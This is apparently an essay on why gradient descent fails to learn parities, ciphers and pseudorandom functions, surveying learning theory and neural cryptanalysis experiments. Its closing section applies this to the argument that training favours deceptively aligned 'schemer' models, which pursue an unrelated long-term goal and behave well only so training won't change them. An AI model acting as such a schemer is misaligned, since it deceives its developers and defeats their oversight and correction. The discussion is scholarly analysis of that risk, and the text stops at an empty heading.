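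Gaussian elimination finds the set by adding examples together. Adding two inputs position by position, with 1 + 1 = 0, and adding their labels the same way gives another correct example. If 110 has label 1 and 010 has label 0, their sum is 100 with label 1, so the first position belongs to the set. The algorithm keeps adding examples until it has, for each position, an input with a 1 in that position only. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) estimates that this takes about n examples and n³ steps for n-bit inputs, which is a million steps for 100 bits.

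Neural networks do much worse. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks with one hidden layer on randomly chosen parities. The layer had ten ReLU neurons for every input bit, more than enough to represent any parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as the inputs got longer. At around 30 bits, where n³ is only 27,000, the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

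### Why the gradient barely depends on the hidden set

The label is +1 if the number of ones in the hidden positions is even and −1 if it is odd. The product of two different parities is the parity of the positions that belong to exactly one of the two hidden sets. There is at least one such position, so the product is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. Its average is therefore zero, which means the two parities are *uncorrelated*. A candidate that is wrong about a single position is right on half of all inputs, the same as a random guess, so a learner can't use accuracy to tell that it is getting close.

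This defeats any learner that works from averages. In a statistical query, the learner chooses a quantity q(x, y) between −1 and 1 that depends on an input and its label, and receives its average to within an error of τ, the *tolerance*. The true average depends on the hidden set only through the parity's correlation with one fixed function of the input, (q(x, +1) − q(x, −1))/2.

Different parities are uncorrelated, so they behave like perpendicular directions. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared components of an arrow along perpendicular directions add up to at most its squared length. Similarly, the squared correlations of a fixed function with all the parities add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² parities can have a correlation above τ with it. For all the others, the average that coin-flip labels would give is an acceptable answer to the query. Each query may therefore rule out no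 more than 1/τ² candidates. With 100-bit inputs and a tolerance τ of 2^−20, about one in a million, a query may rule out only 2^40 of the 2^100 candidates, so the learner may need about 2^60 queries, or 10^18.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues applied the same reasoning directly to the gradient. Let p(x) be the network's output, h(x) the correct label, and g(x) the list of effects that a slight change to each weight has on the output. For the squared error ½(p(x) − h(x))², the gradient is the average of

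(p(x) − h(x)) × g(x).

The average of p(x) × g(x) is the same whatever the target is. Only the average of h(x) × g(x) depends on the target, and each of its entries is a correlation between h and a fixed function. If there are N uncorrelated candidates, the Pythagorean argument shows that

average squared deviation of the gradient ≤ G²/N,

where the deviation is the distance from the mean gradient over all candidates, and G² is the average squared length of g(x).

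With 2^100 candidate parities, the typical deviation is at most 2^−50 times G. The 32-bit numbers common in training keep 24 significant binary digits, so rounding alone can hide a difference this small. Sampling error is an even greater obstacle. Averaging over b random examples leaves an error of roughly 1/√b times the scale of the averaged values, so a learner would need about 2^100 examples to detect the difference. For 30 bits, the deviation is about 2^−15 times G and detecting it would take about a billion examples, which is consistent with the networks failing at around that length.

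The bound holds for every network design and for any setting of the weights chosen without knowledge of the target. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also cite a result by Shamir that gives similarly small deviations for periodic functions of a weighted sum, such as a cosine, when the inputs come from a smooth distribution. The parity bound requires the hidden set to be random, however. If the set is known in advance to contain every position, a suitable network that reads one bit at a time can learn the parity.

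### How noise removes the algebraic shortcut

Gaussian elimination depends on correct labels. For 100-bit inputs, it typically has to add about 50 examples to get an input with a single 1. If each label has a ten percent chance of being flipped, the sum of 50 labels is correct only about 50.0007 percent of the time.

The data still determine the hidden set. According to Barak and colleagues, finding a parity of k positions whose labels flip with probability ½ − ε requires roughly (k log n)/ε² examples. But researchers believe that the number of steps needed to find the set grows as n raised to a multiple of k, even if the noise is very low. Michael Alekhnovich stated this as a conjecture in 2003, and several cryptographic schemes rely on it.

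Noise affects averages far less. Flipping ten percent of the labels shrinks every correlation between the labels and a function of the input by 20 percent, so a learner that works from averages needs only somewhat more data. If the conjecture is right, noisy sparse parities are hard for every algorithm, so gradient descent is no longer at a special disadvantage.

### Sparse parities and hidden progress

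A *sparse* parity has only k relevant positions among n. With 30 bits and four relevant positions, for example, there are 27,405 possible sets of positions. This is far fewer than when any number of positions can be relevant, so the gradient depends more strongly on the target. For a statistical-query learner, the number of queries divided by the square of the tolerance must still be at least proportional to n^k.

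Barak and colleagues tested whether ordinary training comes close to this limit. They used inputs of 10, 20 and 30 bits with two, three or four relevant positions, and fifteen network configurations, from single neurons with oscillating outputs to hidden layers of a thousand neurons. They also varied the loss function, the starting weights and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100 percent accuracy on a test batch within 100,000 steps for at least one of four learning rates. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, also succeeded, but only with batches of at least 16. The number of steps grew roughly as n raised to a small multiple of k, but more steeply for longer inputs.

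In most runs, accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose abruptly. This could mean that training searches at random until it happens upon the answer, but three findings count against that:

- A random search is more likely to succeed on its first attempt than on any particular later one. In a million runs, none finished much earlier than the median.
- The time to success depended mainly on the starting weights, and much less on which examples the network saw.
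- Widening the network, which would be like running many searches in parallel, did not shorten training in proportion.

From the start of training, the gradient contains a weak but consistent signal about which bits are relevant. For a single ReLU neuron whose weights all equal 1, and a loss that rewards agreement between its output and the label, the gradient for the weight on bit i is, up to sign, the average of the label times x_i over the inputs that activate the neuron. If bit i is one of the k bits whose parity is the label, multiplying by x_i cancels it and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. Otherwise the product is a parity of k + 1 bits. The neuron is active when most of the input bits are +1, and this majority function correlates more strongly with the shorter parity. The gap between the two correlations is about n^(−(k−1)/2), so about n^(k−1) examples are enough to detect it.

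The weights on relevant bits therefore drift steadily while the others wander. Barak and colleagues measured how far the most-changed weight moved from its starting value and found clear progress long before the loss improved. For an idealized network, they prove that the error stays at or above 49 percent for almost all of the time before success. When they trained networks repeatedly on a limited sample, some first memorized the sample and only much later learned the parity, a pattern known as *grokking*.

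A network with 100 hidden neurons also found three relevant positions among 50 when 49 percent of the labels had been flipped. This tolerance for noise makes it very unlikely that the networks were carrying out Gaussian elimination.

For the random parities tested earlier, about half of the positions are relevant, and the signal is far too weak to accumulate in a feasible time.

### Staircases and the order of learning

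Whether gradient descent can find a hard pattern also depends on what else the data contain. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare two functions of four hidden bits among d inputs, with each bit written as +1 or −1:

- z1 + z1z2 + z1z2z3 + z1z2z3z4
- z1z2z3z4

The single product is a sparse parity, so the network has to identify all four bits at once. The longer formula is a *staircase*, whose first term depends on only one bit, which gradient descent finds quickly. Once the network responds to z1, the term z1z2 makes z2 easy to find, and so on up to the fourth bit.

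They measure this with *leap complexity*. For any ordering of the products in a function, we can count how many new variables each product introduces and take the largest count. The leap is the smallest value this largest count can have across all orderings. It is 1 for the staircase and 4 for the single product. They conjecture that a function with leap L takes about d^(L−1) steps to learn, or about d steps if L is 1. With 100 inputs, that is about a hundred steps for the staircase and a million for the product, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

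The staircase has the longer description, even though gradient descent learns it an estimated ten thousand times faster. Choosing four of 100 input bits takes about 22 bits of information, and the staircase also requires their order, which brings its total to about 26.5 bits. Its formula is also longer.

In a simulation with 100 inputs and 300 neurons, Abbe and colleagues trained a network on a sum of four products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, each including all the variables of the one before. The network learned the products in that order. The loss stayed flat until the network picked up the next group of variables, then dropped.

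Whether a network learns a pattern can therefore depend on what it learned earlier. Learning a target that consists only of a product of eight variables would take about d^7 steps, where d is the number of inputs. If the target also includes the product of the first four, the estimate falls to d^3. With 100 inputs, that reduces the estimate from 10^14 steps to a million. Solomonoff induction doesn't depend on easier patterns in this way, because its mixture includes every program from the start.

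The general formula remains a conjecture. It covers fully connected networks with symmetric random starting weights, a fixed number of relevant variables and a new example at every step, and it allows for rare exceptions. Abbe and colleagues proved a version for networks with one hidden layer, trained on some functions of Gaussian inputs with a modified form of gradient descent.

### Networks built to imitate other algorithms

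The limits described so far do not apply to every network. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon point out that the small deviation of the gradient does not by itself prove that training on batches cannot learn parities. The bound applies to the average over all possible inputs, while a real gradient is computed from particular examples. The right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from gradients on a list of random inputs.

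*On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that for any efficient learning algorithm, there is a network on which gradient descent does almost as well, provided the gradient is precise enough for the batch size. If gradient entries are limited to values between −1 and 1, a precision ρ smaller than 1/(8b) is enough, where b is the batch size. For a batch of 1,000 examples, that means 13 binary digits are enough.

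The proof uses the gradient to reveal individual examples. Each entry of the gradient can equal the share of the batch that has some property, such as a first bit of 1. In a batch of 1,000 examples, this share is a multiple of 1/1,000, so a precise enough gradient gives the exact count. The network builds a string one bit at a time, using a new batch at each step and choosing each bit with probability proportional to these counts, until only one example in the batch matches the string. It can then read that example's remaining bits and its label. Once the network has collected enough examples, a part of it that works like an ordinary computer circuit runs the chosen algorithm on them.

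Gradient descent learns parities on a network built to imitate Gaussian elimination. The designer has to build the algorithm into the wiring and starting weights, and the construction uses an unusual neuron with five linear pieces. The network's size and the number of training steps grow polynomially with the resources the algorithm uses. The result is not evidence that an ordinary network with random starting weights would find Gaussian elimination.

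Coarser gradients or larger batches limit even a specially designed network. If b is well above (log n)/ρ², and the network size and number of steps are polynomial, gradient descent can learn no more than a statistical-query algorithm can. The theorems do not cover the range between these two regimes.

Abbe and colleagues also show that an efficient algorithm with access to examples can carry out any training run of a network built without the key, so no such network gets around the cryptographic limit.

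### Training on intermediate steps

A parity becomes easy to learn if the training data show how to compute it one bit at a time. Start with a running total of 0 and go through the input from left to right. At each position in the hidden set, add the input bit to the total, with 1 + 1 = 0, and at every other position leave the total unchanged. The final total is the parity.

If the data include the running total after each position, the learner faces 100 separate choices between two rules instead of one choice among 2^100 sets. Any example with a 1 in a given position shows whether that position belongs to the set. After 27 random examples, the chance that some position has never contained a 1 is below one in a million.

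The intermediate totals also help gradient descent. Each new total equals either the previous total or the parity of the previous total and one input bit. Even if training has to identify which earlier values matter, the network only has to learn a parity of at most two values for each total. Ordinary training can find parities this sparse.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues saw a similar effect with images. Each example consisted of k small pictures of a line that sloped either up or down, and the final label was the parity of the slopes. The researchers trained some networks with only the final label and gave others of the same kind the slope of each line as well. The networks that received the slopes learned much faster. They trained for 2,500 steps, while the others trained for 20,000. As k increased, the networks with only the final label stopped making progress. Their gradients were noisier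 and depended less on the target function.

On small problems, networks can find intermediate steps unaided. Barak and colleagues trained three-layer networks whose neurons squared their inputs, so a single layer could represent a parity of at most two bits. A four-bit parity therefore required a second layer to combine two-bit parities from the first. The first layer would get no useful gradient if trained alone, but when they trained all the layers together, every run succeeded within 20,000 steps on inputs of up to 30 bits.

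Training data that include intermediate steps can make far more complicated functions learnable. Any efficient computation can be written as a circuit of gates that each combine two bits. If each example lists the value at every gate, always in the same order, a learner can work out each gate separately by checking which pair of earlier values and which operation fit the examples. With 1,000 listed values, there are about 500,000 pairs and 16 possible operations, or about 8 million combinations per gate. Small errors may add up across gates, so larger circuits need larger samples.

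This would work even for a cipher, but only because a complete record reveals the key. AES begins by adding the key to the input block bit by bit, so anyone who sees the block and the result can subtract one from the other to get the key. In the tree construction of a pseudorandom function, a complete record would likewise include the labels above the leaves, which must stay secret.

Recorded intermediate steps can make a pseudorandom function learnable only if they contain information that no efficient algorithm could compute from the inputs and labels. If an efficient algorithm could produce the steps from the inputs and labels alone, a distinguisher could add them to its own data before running the learner, and the proof that no efficient learner succeeds would still hold. For parities with noise-free labels, the steps can be computed efficiently, because Gaussian elimination finds the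 hidden set and the running totals follow from the set and the inputs. Recording the totals therefore only saves gradient descent from having to find the set through averages.

### Loss landscapes around pseudorandom functions

A *loss landscape* represents each setting of a network's weights as a location and the network's error with those weights as the height at that location. One conjecture in AI safety discussions is that the landscape oscillates wildly around weights that compute a pseudorandom function. If so, gradient descent would get stuck in local minima or wander for an exponentially long time.

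Training does fail on these functions if one-way functions exist, but the proof doesn't depend on the shape of the loss landscape. The evidence from parities also suggests a different cause, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues traced the failure on parities to gradients that contain almost no information about the target. They found no sign that local minima were responsible for the failures they studied.

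A similar argument applies to pseudorandom functions. Suppose that, at some point in training, the gradient on new examples differed noticeably from what it would be if a truly random function had produced the labels. A distinguisher could train the network to that point, estimate the gradient and tell the two functions apart. No efficient distinguisher can do this, so the loss landscape that training encounters is almost the same as it would be with random labels. The network's design may still make that landscape uneven, but the key has no noticeable effect on the part that training reaches.

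This argument does not cover weights close to the solution, since weights that compute the function contain the key. Even there, the error need not oscillate as the weights change. A designer can build the cipher from neurons that round their inputs, so that small changes to the weights leave every output unchanged and the error stays at zero. Abbe and colleagues use a neuron with a flat middle section partly so that their networks can tolerate small drifts in the weights. The conjecture therefore fails for some ways of encoding a cipher, though it could still hold for others.

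Slightly more than n examples are enough to determine a parity on n bits, so the argument for the conjecture is mistaken when it also includes parities among the functions that require an intractable number of examples. Without noise, the hard part is finding the parity through gradients or other averages.

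## Networks trained on ciphers and pseudorandom number generators

Most random number generators in ordinary software are not pseudorandom in the cryptographic sense. Their designers wanted speed and output that passes statistical tests, and transformers can learn to predict some of these generators. Networks also have some success with ciphers when researchers remove most of the encryption steps, but their accuracy falls toward chance as the steps are added back. The programs for these generators and ciphers take a few lines of code plus at most about a hundred secret bits.

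### Linear congruential generators

A *linear congruential generator* multiplies its last number x by a fixed multiplier a, adds a fixed increment c, and keeps the remainder after division by a modulus m:

next number = (a × x + c) mod m.

With m = 16, a = 5, c = 3 and a starting number of 1, the second number is 5 × 1 + 3 = 8. The third is 11, the remainder of 43 after division by 16. The full cycle is

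1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4, 7, 6,

and then the sequence repeats. Anyone who knows m can find a and c from the first three numbers. They differ by 7 and then by 3, and each difference is a times the previous one, so 7a must leave a remainder of 3. Only a = 5 does, and then c = 8 − 5 = 3.

The sequence also has simpler regularities. Odd and even numbers alternate, and the remainders after division by 4 repeat in the order 1, 0, 3, 2. In binary, the lowest bit repeats every two numbers, the lowest two bits every four, and the lowest three every eight.

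In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) trained transformers to predict the next number in such sequences. They tested the networks on multipliers and increments absent from training, so a network had to work out the pattern from the earlier numbers in the test sequence, its *context*. For m = 2,048, a one-layer transformer was enough. For m = 2^32, they trained two-layer networks for 200,000 steps on about a million sequences of 512 numbers. One run in five reached 100 percent accuracy and stayed there, while a random guess would be right about once in four billion tries. At m = 2^20, every run they show succeeded.

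A network needed at least three layers to predict sequences when the modulus was also new. A six-layer network with 76 million weights, trained on 4.2 million sequences, could do this for moduli up to 2^16.

Tao and colleagues also worked out much of what the one-layer network computes. It represents each number as a list of values, and these lists group the numbers by their remainders after division by 2, 4, 8 and so on, which amounts to writing them in binary. Attention, the part of a transformer that brings in information from earlier positions, draws mainly on the number 2^k places back, for the largest k the context allows. The lowest k bits repeat at that distance, so the network can copy them. It computes the higher bits from several other positions. When the researchers blocked all positions except the most heavily weighted one, the network still predicted the low bits correctly but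 not the high ones.

In the networks trained to handle unknown moduli, one component estimates the modulus from the largest numbers seen so far. The researchers gave a network a sequence with a modulus of 2,048, but replaced this component's output with its output for a modulus of 1,024. The network then often predicted numbers below 1,024.

This method needs a long context because higher bits take longer to repeat. For a known modulus m, the context needed for full accuracy grows roughly as m^(1/4). That is exponential in the number of bits in m, with the context doubling for every four bits added. By contrast, the algebra in the example needs only three numbers for any full-cycle generator whose modulus is a known power of two. As with parities, training finds a working method but misses a much more efficient one.

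The experiments also show why tests need generators with new parameters. Some training sequences repeated within the context, and the networks learned to copy those first. They learned the general rule later, and only then succeeded on new generators. Networks trained only on sequences with short cycles never generalized.

### Generators that scramble their output

A *permuted congruential generator* keeps the number x hidden and outputs a scrambled part of it. In one version with a 16-bit hidden number, the program adds the upper eight bits to the lower eight, bit by bit, with 1 + 1 = 0. It then rotates the result, and the top three bits of the hidden number determine how far. The scrambling adds only a few operations to the program. The default generator in NumPy, a widely used library for numerical computing, works this way with a 128-bit hidden number and 64-bit outputs.

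In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, Tao and Barkeshli (2025) trained four-layer transformers on the outputs of small pseudorandom number generators. For modulus m = 2^16, the training data was about 540 million numbers from a million generators, which covered one in 512 of the possible combinations of multiplier and increment. Given 128 outputs from a new generator, the network predicted the next one almost perfectly, while guessing would be right 0.4 percent of the time. In a simpler variant that outputs just the top bit of the hidden number, accuracy reached 95 percent at the 256th output, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

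To reach 90 percent accuracy, the network needs about ½√m previous outputs in its context, where m is the modulus. This number grows faster than it does for the unscrambled generators. At the largest modulus tested, 2^22, it is 1,024 outputs, and the network there had 52 million weights and trained on about 5.4 billion numbers. If the same rule held for NumPy's generator, the network would need about 9 × 10^18 outputs.

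Training also stalled as the modulus grew. With m = 2^20, a network that started from random weights reached only 4 percent accuracy after 75,000 steps, where chance is 0.1 percent. The multiplier, increment and starting number together take only six more bits at m = 2^20 than at m = 2^18. A network of the same design did far better within the same number of steps when it started from weights trained on m = 2^18, and mixing in a few easier sequences early in training helped further. The design could therefore represent a good solution, but training from random weights failed to find it.

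Tao and Barkeshli attribute the benefit of the easier sequences to the vectors that represent the outputs. These vectors group outputs by the number and arrangement of their zeros, ignoring rotations, and the same grouping works for larger moduli. An easier version of a secure pseudorandom function could not help in this way, because a distinguisher could produce the easier examples itself.

The output of these generators can pass standard tests of randomness without being hard to predict. Permuted generators pass BigCrush, a demanding set of statistical tests, once the hidden number has about 49 bits. NumPy's version uses a far larger hidden number, yet Tao and Barkeshli cite an attack that reconstructs it from 64 outputs when the multiplier is known, using up to 20,000 hours of processor time. The networks' successes are weaker evidence of this, because with a 22-bit hidden number the sequence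 repeats after about four million outputs, far too soon to pass BigCrush. Tao and Barkeshli leave cryptographically secure generators to future work.

### Ciphers with some of their rounds removed

Block ciphers repeat a short sequence of operations, called a *round*, many times. Speck32/64, a small cipher that the US National Security Agency published in 2013, has a 64-bit key and encrypts 32-bit blocks in 22 rounds. Each round splits the block into two halves, rotates the left half by seven bits, adds the right half to it and mixes in 16 bits derived from the key. It then rotates the right half by two bits and combines it with the new left half.

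Researchers usually test whether networks can distinguish a cipher's output from random data. *Neural Cryptanalysis* (2019) sets the harder task of predicting encrypted blocks from examples, without the key, which is closer to learning a pseudorandom function.

In 2019, Aron Gohr trained a network to tell whether two encrypted blocks came from original blocks that differed in a single chosen bit. Half of the examples were pairs of this kind, and in the other half the original blocks were unrelated. After a few rounds of encryption, some differences between the encrypted blocks are still more common in the first group than in the second. Benamira, Gerault and colleagues report in *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* that Gohr's network had about 100,000 weights. It trained on ten million pairs, with keys drawn at random.

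Zhang, Wang and Wang (2024), in *Improving Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis*, used a larger network and gave it up to sixteen pairs per example, all encrypted under the same key. *Improved (Related-key) Differential-based Neural Distinguishers for SIMON and SIMECK Block Ciphers* (2022) covers Simon, a sister cipher of Speck. Ge and Wang (2026), in *Improved Related-Key Differential Neural Distinguishers for SPN Block Ciphers*, studied the cipher PRESENT in an easier setting, in which the keys also differ in a chosen way. In all three papers, random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time.

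| Cipher and study | Rounds in full cipher | Accuracy by number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Speck, one pair (Gohr, as reported by Benamira and colleagues) | 22 | 5: 92.9%; 6: 78.8%; 7: 61.6%; 8: 51.4% |
| Speck, sixteen pairs (Zhang and colleagues) | 22 | 6: 99.9%; 7: 89.6%; 8: 58.5%; 9: 50.5% |
| Simon (*Improved (Related-key) Differential-based Neural Distinguishers for SIMON and SIMECK Block Ciphers*) | 32 | 9: 91.8%; 10: 69.8%; 11: 56.1%; 12: 51.5% |
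| PRESENT, four pairs, related keys (Ge and Wang) | 31 | 7: 95.6%; 8: 72.0%; 9: 53.7% |

Zhang and colleagues tested their network on a million examples, for which the standard error is about 0.05 percentage points, so its accuracy of 50.5 percent is better than chance. They could not get this result by training on nine rounds from the start. They first had to train the network on easier versions of the task.

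Their network's edge over chance shrank from 8.5 percentage points at eight rounds to 0.5 at nine, a factor of 17. The number of examples needed to detect an edge grows as one over the square of the edge, so detection at nine rounds takes almost 300 times as many examples. *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* (2025) likewise attributes the limits of networks at high round counts to the amount of data they would need.

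Changing the input can let a network attack about one more round of a cipher. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis*, reached nine rounds of Speck after preprocessing the data to simplify the task. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks on Lightweight Block Ciphers Simon32/64 and Simeck32/64* (2025) reports 71.2 percent accuracy on 13 rounds of Simon, less than half of the full cipher, using a different kind of input difference and dozens of encrypted blocks per example.

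The networks seem to detect traces that the last rounds have not erased. A method that looks up each difference in a full table of probabilities had 75.8 percent accuracy at six rounds, and Gohr's network did slightly better. Benamira and colleagues found that the network also uses information about differences one or two rounds before the end. They built a method without a neural network that matched its accuracy for five to seven rounds. *Local Constraints Behind Fourier Analysis of Neural Distinguishers for SPECK32/64* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces the main patterns to how digits carry over in the last addition.

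Memorization cannot explain these results, because the keys vary. It could if the key were fixed, since Speck32/64 has only 2^32 possible blocks and a table of about 17 gigabytes could hold the whole encryption function. A learner that had seen every block could answer perfectly without finding any pattern. The theorems avoid this problem because they concern inputs the learner has almost certainly not seen.

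### Ciphers at full strength

The review *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) concludes that networks fail against ciphers as used in practice. It cites work in which a network estimates how much information encrypted messages reveal about the originals. This work found no exploitable signal for AES in suitable modes, but did find one when AES encrypts each block separately under the same key. In that mode, identical message blocks always produce identical encrypted blocks, so repetitions in the message remain visible. A truly random function would reveal the same repetitions, so the signal isn't evidence that AES fails to be pseudorandom.

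The theorems predict that networks will fail on full-strength AES if AES is secure, but their failure doesn't prove that it is secure or that one-way functions exist. Networks also fail on easy problems. The review reports that most of the language models in one comparison, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2024, solved less than 2 percent of the Vigenère cipher tasks, although codebreakers could solve that cipher by hand in the nineteenth century. A different network or training method might also succeed where these failed.

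### Learning with errors

Several groups have trained transformers on *learning with errors*, the problem behind some of the hardness results for small networks. *SALSA* (2022) describes it as finding a secret list of n numbers from noisy sums. Suppose the secret is (1, 0, 1) and the random list is (5, 9, 14). The sum is 5 + 14 = 19, or 2 modulo 17. Adding a noise term of 1 gives 3, and the learner is given only (5, 9, 14) and 3. Without noise, Gaussian elimination would find the secret.

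In published work, networks have succeeded mainly with secrets that consist of zeros and a few ones. Designers of encryption that allows calculations on encrypted data have considered using such secrets because they make computation faster. *SALSA PICANTE* (Li, Malhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that the original SALSA method worked for lists of up to 128 numbers with at most four ones and needed millions of samples. There are only about 10.7 million ways to place four ones among 128 positions, so a computer could also test every candidate.

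Li and colleagues recovered secrets with 60 ones among 350 positions. There are about 2^227 such secrets, far too many to test one by one. According to *Salsa Fresca* (2024), later work reached n = 512, and the next target was n = 1,024, a size used in practical designs. However, the later methods also rely on a classical lattice algorithm to process the samples first, as *NoMod* (2025) describes. *Salsa Fresca* identifies this step as a bottleneck, and *Is ML-Based Cryptanalysis Inherently Limited?* notes a continuing debate over how far machine learning outperforms classical methods.

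### Program length and measured learnability

Program length is a poor guide to which of these sources a network can learn. The code for six rounds of Speck differs from the code for nine or 22 only in the number of repetitions. Writing 22 in binary takes just two more bits than writing 6, and the key has 64 bits in every case, so the error bound for Solomonoff induction would hardly change. Yet with sixteen pairs, accuracy drops from 99.9 percent at six rounds to 50.5 percent at nine.

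A linear congruential generator with m = 2^32 has more secret bits than Speck, up to 96 across its multiplier, increment and starting number. Both programs fit in a few lines, though the generator's is somewhat shorter. A transformer can learn to predict the generator perfectly, but networks barely distinguish nine-round Speck from random data, even though distinguishing is easier than predicting.

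Learnability also depends on details that hardly affect the length of the program. When Tao and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 256 (2^8), their networks did better on moduli that are powers of 2. In base 243 (3^5), they did better on powers of 3. In each case, the digits line up with the repeating parts of the sequence. Multipliers mathematicians had selected for good statistical quality were also harder to learn than arbitrary ones of the same size.

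Within a single family of problems, shorter descriptions often go with easier learning. A larger modulus adds bits to the program and lengthens the context a network needs. In learning with errors, a secret with four ones among 128 positions takes only about 23 bits to specify, compared with 128 bits for an arbitrary binary secret, and the sparse secret is easier to find. But in these comparisons, only the size of the problem changes, not its structure. Adding rounds to Speck barely lengthens the program, yet it removes the partial patterns that the networks rely on.

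## Where hardness meets the simplicity argument about goals

The simplicity argument about goals relies on program length to predict what a trained network will pursue, but program length is a poor guide to which ciphers a network can learn. Cryptographic hardness therefore contradicts one premise of the argument, though the goals in dispute differ from ciphers in ways that limit how much this matters.

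### The premises

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* compares three kinds of model that would all behave perfectly in training. The first has the developers' goal written out in full. The second has a goal like "do what these people want" and uses its knowledge of the world to identify the right people and the right sense of "want". The third has an unrelated long-term goal, such as collecting gold coins, and behaves well only so that training won't change it. Hubinger calls the third kind deceptively aligned, and Carlsmith calls it a schemer.

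The argument that training favors the deceptive model has four premises:

1. Several goals fit the training data equally well.
2. Among the functions that fit the data, training tends to select the simpler ones, whatever path it takes.
3. A function is simple, in the sense that matters here, if it has a short description.
4. Some unintended goals have shorter descriptions than the intended one.

To support the fourth premise, Hubinger divides each model into knowledge about the world, a planning procedure, and a goal. All three kinds of model need the same knowledge and planning ability to do well, so they differ only in the length of the goal. The more complicated the developers' wishes are, the more bits it takes to write them out. A reference to those wishes is shorter, but it still has to pick out exactly the right thing. The deceptive model only needs the shortest possible long-term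 goal, whose length doesn't depend on how complicated the developers' wishes are.

The third premise comes from Solomonoff induction, where it holds by construction. There, a goal that takes ten fewer bits to describe has about a thousand times the weight. Hubinger also measures the advantage of deceptive models in bits. He thinks developers could perhaps overcome a 10-bit advantage with a simple method, such as combining several models, but they might have to redesign training to overcome one of 10,000 bits. He says the size of the advantage is unclear.

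### The case that training approximates Solomonoff induction

Gradient descent contains no explicit preference for short programs, but Bushnaq has argued that networks may still favor them, because their weight settings behave like programs. A network's weights take up a fixed number of bits, like the padded programs in his error bound. If a function needs only some of those bits to have particular values, the others can be anything. If one function needs 10,000 bits set correctly and another needs 10,010, a random setting of the weights is about a thousand times as likely to compute the first. If training amounts to a random choice among the settings that fit the data, it favors simple functions much as the Solomonoff mixture does.

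There is some evidence for both steps. Mingard, Rees and colleagues found in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023) that small networks with random weights compute highly compressible functions far more often than incompressible ones. Hubinger cites related work which found that gradient descent is about as likely to arrive at a particular function as random weights that fit the data are to compute it. This suggests that the path of training makes little difference.

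Hubinger also cites an experiment with translation models, in which networks just large enough to fit the training data did worst on new text and larger ones did better. He concludes that real data tend to come from short programs rather than fast ones. If so, developers who want their models to generalize will choose training methods that favor short descriptions.

*Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026), an essay by the researcher Zach Furman, defends a similar hypothesis, that deep learning in effect constructs programs in a feasible amount of time. He says the idea is common among researchers at leading AI companies, though they seldom write it down in full.

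The mathematical support is for Bayesian learning, which keeps every weight setting under consideration and adjusts each one's probability after each example. *Proof idea* sketches a way to prove that Bayesian learning on transformers or recurrent networks is equivalent to a form of Solomonoff induction over programs with limited computation. Bushnaq's derivation also describes Bayesian learning on networks. Gradient descent keeps only one setting at a time. Bushnaq has called his comparison an oversimplified story, and he agrees that what gradient descent can find largely determines what networks learn.

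Carlsmith questions a theorem that people sometimes quote in support of the comparison, which is that random weights compute a function of Kolmogorov complexity K with probability at most about 2^−K. He suspects that the theorem has almost no content, because it seems to apply to any way of drawing the weights, and he finds the experiments more informative. The theorem also gives only an upper limit, so it implies that complicated functions are rare, but functions with short descriptions could be rare too.

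### The objection

If one-way functions exist, there are functions with short descriptions that no efficient learner can learn, though Solomonoff induction can. Training may therefore not find a short description that fits the data, even when one exists. The error bound for Solomonoff induction is proved for a mixture of all programs, and it does not carry over to a learner that cannot search them.

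Furman raises this difficulty for his own hypothesis in comments on the essay. A Bayesian learner gives pseudorandom functions some prior probability, he points out, because a large enough network can have one built into its weights, but gradient descent will "basically never" find them. He thinks there is a good chance that the Bayesian account is "like 80% of the story" and that the rest depends on how learning proceeds.

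Furman also gives a more general reason for the gap. A function has low Kolmogorov complexity if some short program computes it. Gradient descent uses only the current weights and the effects of small changes to them, so it has no access to that program. Two networks that compute exactly the same function can still develop differently under further training because their weights differ.

Hubinger considers a case where training can reach essentially all the weight settings with minimal error and then picks the simplest. This assumption fails for ciphers, because some settings compute a cipher with the right key but training doesn't reach them. He also considers a preference for functions that take little time to run, which would count against deceptive models because they have to reason about how to behave. Like the speed prior, this preference doesn't account for the time it takes to find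 a function, so it doesn't count against ciphers.

The objection would stand even with a complete proof that Bayesian learning on networks is a bounded form of Solomonoff induction. With any time limit that allows ordinary computation, the bounded form still learns ciphers. If one-way functions exist, such a proof would therefore imply that no efficient algorithm can carry out Bayesian learning on networks for all data. Gradient descent must then stop resembling random sampling on some data. This could easily have gone undetected in the experiments, which used standard data sets and small Boolean functions that nobody had designed to conceal a key.

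The argument from generalization has a similar weakness. Good performance on new real-world data is evidence that the data contain patterns an efficient learner can use. Having such patterns is a narrower kind of simplicity than having a short description, since labels generated by a cipher have a short description but lack usable patterns.

Carlsmith adds that this explanation doesn't readily extend to goals. Favoring simple patterns may help a network model the world if the world's patterns are simple. But unless some form of moral realism is true, there is no true goal for the network to discover, so a preference for simple goals brings no similar benefit. He finds it more plausible that networks would favor simple goals because a simpler algorithm uses fewer of the network's weights, which leaves more free for other tasks.

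### What Belrose and Hubinger disagree about

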